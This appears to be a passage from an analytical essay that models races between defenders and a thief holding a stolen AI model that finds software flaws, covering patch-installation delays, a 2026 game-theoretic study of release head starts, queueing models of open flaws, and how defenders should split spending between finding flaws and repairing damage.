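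A developer can add computing power after a theft, but defenders have a head start only if they were already using the model when the thief took it. A developer that keeps its strongest model to itself for months therefore needs to use it during that time to defend other people's software, or the defenders of that software would have no head start after a theft.

A head start helps the defenders less when flaws are hard to find. If each side would need 300 days on average to find a flaw, the thief wins 52% of the time when the defenders have no head start and 39% of the time when they have a 90-day head start. The calculation leaves out flaws that the defenders would never find. For those flaws, the overlap between the two searches matters more than speed.

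### Adding slow installation

Releasing a fix ends the race to find the flaw, but it also shows the thief where the flaw was. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), working backwards from a fix to an attack once took days or weeks and now takes hours.

Organisations install fixes far more slowly. The median time to patch was 32 days in the previous edition of Verizon's annual data breach report (Tenable, *Vulnerability Watch*, 2026). It grew by 11 days in a year (Tenable, *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, 2026), to 43 days.

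Suppose that every 43 days, half of the machines still without a fix receive it. One day after the fix is released, 98% of machines are still vulnerable. A thief who needs a day to build an attack from the fix can therefore use that attack against almost every machine, even though the defenders found the flaw first. Without a head start, winning the race mainly protects people whose software updates itself within hours, such as most users of web browsers.

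A head start gives people time to install fixes too, but 90 days is too short for this. Of those 90 days, 14 go to the repair, which leaves x = 76 days for finding the flaw and installing the fix. With an installation rate of m = 0.693/43 per day, the average share of machines still open on the day of the theft is

[d × e^(−mx) − m × e^(−dx)]/(d − m)

When the thief got the model, 49% of machines would still be vulnerable to a given flaw, even though he had only a 4% chance of finding it before its fix was released. He could work from the fixes released over the previous months and wouldn't need to search for zero-days. If the defenders had a head start of 180 days, the share of vulnerable machines would fall to 13%.

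Even 13% is probably optimistic, because the calculation assumes that machines keep receiving the fix at the same rate. After Heartbleed, patching almost stopped while many devices were still vulnerable.

### The Oracle's Gambit

In July 2026, Landolt and colleagues studied a more detailed race as a game involving an AI lab, a defender and an adversary. The lab moves first, deciding how many weeks the defender may use a new model before the adversary gets it. It can also release the model to both at once or withhold it from both. The defender and adversary then compete over one to three flaws for 48 one-week rounds.

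In each round, the defender and the adversary can each attempt one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The adversary has to find the flaw and build an attack, which he can then use every week. Once the defender has shipped a patch, the adversary can also work backwards from it, even if he hasn't found the flaw himself.

Each attack does one unit of damage, multiplied by the share of machines that still lack the patch. That share is 100% until the patch ships, then falls by about 11 percentage points a week and reaches zero after nine weeks. Landolt and colleagues based this pace on the software industry's average repair time of 63 days. They score the defender's *welfare* as a negative number, the sum of the total damage and a small penalty for each action he takes.

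Giving both sides a better model hardly helped the defender. When both moved from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Claude Mythos Preview, welfare improved only from −13.79 to −13.22, while attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the adversary had Claude Opus 4.6, the model before it, welfare rose to −9.47 and attack frequency fell to 0.26.

Landolt and colleagues attribute the poor result of equal access to the defender having more steps to complete. Their success rates suggest a second cause. A step that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average, so each side's expected time for a single flaw is the sum of 1/p over its steps.

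| Model used by both sides | Adversary has a working attack after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |

With the oldest model, the defender is slightly faster despite having extra steps. The defender falls behind with newer models because they improve more at building attacks than at writing and testing patches. If future models improved more at testing, equal access could help the defender.

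Nobody has measured these success rates in practice. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, who estimated the rates from published test results. When they varied the rates at random within the range of the simulated experts' disagreement, giving the defender a head start was still the lab's best choice in 80% to 95% of trials. The benefit of a head start is therefore fairly robust within the game, but its best length is not. With two flaws, the best length was 24 weeks, which improved welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate release. With one flaw, it was 12 weeks. Both lengths also depend on a penalty for delay that Landolt and colleagues chose themselves.

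Of the success rates they compared, those for patch testing and patch writing had the largest effects on the defender's welfare. This fits the simple race, where a long repair limits what faster searching can achieve.

### Where a theft differs from a release

Landolt and colleagues studied how a lab should release a model. Their closest case to a theft is immediate release, in which attackers and defenders get the new model in the same week. If defenders have already used the model for some months, the theft is more like the end of a head start, except that the thief chooses when it ends.

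A theft can also leave defenders worse off than any case in the game. The thief may have the model for weeks before anyone notices, whereas the lab in the game never gives it to the adversary before the defender. The game's defender can also see the adversary's progress on every flaw, which real defenders would not, so he knows which patch is most urgent.

In other ways the game is too pessimistic. Its adversary tries to do as much damage as possible, whereas a spy might use one flaw on only a few targets. Each side also gets one attempt a week, so the defender cannot benefit from having more computers or more staff. The game includes at most three flaws, so it does not cover the case where a model finds thousands and maintainers have to choose among them.

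### Flaws waiting in a queue

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models many flaws together as a queue. New flaws join it, and each leaves when someone patches it or an attacker exploits it. In the paper's example, defenders can patch flaws only half as fast as they arrive, and attackers exploit more flaws when more are open. AI then speeds things up by a factor of four.

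| | New flaws per unit of time | Average number open, relative to a fixed level | Flaws exploited per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 42% | 2.06 |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 42% | 8.24 |
| AI for attackers only | 20 | 81% | 13.23 |

If both sides speed up fourfold and new flaws also arrive four times as fast, the average number of open flaws stays the same. Attackers exploit four times as many flaws in a given period, but still 41% of new ones. In an old program with a fixed stock of flaws, the same speedup would lead to roughly the same number of exploited flaws in a quarter of the time. This would still hurt victims, who would have less time to recover between attacks. If only the attackers have AI, they exploit 66% of new flaws, so defenders would do badly if they lacked access to the model when it was stolen.

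Cosandal and colleagues reach a harsher result with a different queueing model. They assume that each attacker who uses a flaw attracts others, so the number of attackers can grow until the flaw is patched. They also assume that new flaws arrive at a constant rate, regardless of AI. The average number of exploits per flaw then stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders find flaws and their spare patching capacity, which is the patching rate minus the arrival rate of new flaws.

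| | Attackers' growth rate | Defenders' finding rate | Spare patching capacity | Average exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Both sides twice as capable | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | no upper limit |

After the doubling, defenders have plenty of patching capacity but find flaws slightly too slowly. Most flaws still attract a limited number of attackers, but the average number per flaw has no limit because a few flaws stay hidden from the defenders long enough to attract enormous numbers.

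The calculation suits a thief who publishes the weights, because one who keeps the model secret would not attract imitators in this way. Cosandal and colleagues prove that defenders with a fixed budget minimise exploits when the rate at which they find vulnerabilities equals their spare patching capacity. Reports far outnumbered patches in Glasswing, so by this rule the next dollar of a surge should go to patching.

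Real queues are less regular than those in either calculation. Yun and colleagues examined 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found that very long repair delays were much more common than simple formulas predict. A few slow projects could therefore leave flaws open long after a surge had fixed most others.

### Shortening a break-in

Defenders can also limit the damage after a thief has got in. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) analyses a game in which a defender divides money between finding flaws before an attack and repairing the damage afterwards. An attacker sees this choice and decides how hard to search. The game is about flaws in AI systems, but defenders of ordinary software face the same choice.

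One example compares a defender who can pay for both finding flaws and repairing damage faster with one whose repair speed is fixed. The attacker breaks in with a probability of 0.58 in both cases. The expected time under attack, counting cases with no break-in as zero, falls from 0.58 to 0.25 units when the defender can buy faster repair. This defender moves some money from finding flaws to repairing damage, so break-ins do not become rarer.

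This result holds only while the defender spends on both and attacks are still worthwhile for the attacker. In another example, the defender improves only his repairs, and the chance of a break-in falls from 50% to 36% because a shorter break-in is worth less to the attacker. A surge should therefore include people who find and remove intruders. Deterring the thief altogether is less likely to work, since searching for flaws costs him little once he has the model.

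### What each side can change

Access to source code and greater computing power both help the defenders search faster. But if a repair takes 14 days, the thief wins at least 37% of the time no matter how fast the defenders search. They can lower this minimum by assigning their best people to the most dangerous flaws first. If they fix those flaws in two days, the thief wins 53% of the time against defenders who search equally fast and 15% of the time against defenders who search ten times as fast.

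Protections that need no patch can work even faster. If owners could block access to a vulnerable feature within a day of the flaw's discovery, the last figure would fall from 15% to 12%. Taking a machine off the internet helps even against flaws that only the thief has found, but few organisations could do without the service for long.

The thief's main advantage is that he needs only one flaw to get in. Suppose his target runs a program with ten serious flaws, and the defenders' 90-day head start leaves him a 4% chance of finding each one before they fix it. He still has about a one in three chance of finding at least one in time. With 50 such flaws, his chance is 87%.

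The attacker also chooses the target. Suppose the defenders have ten times his computing power but spread it evenly over 100 products, while he searches only one. If search speed is proportional to computing power, they search that product at a tenth of his speed. If he needs 30 days on average to find a flaw in it, he will find the flaw before they fix it 94% of the time if they start on the day of the theft, and 71% of the time if they started 90 days earlier.
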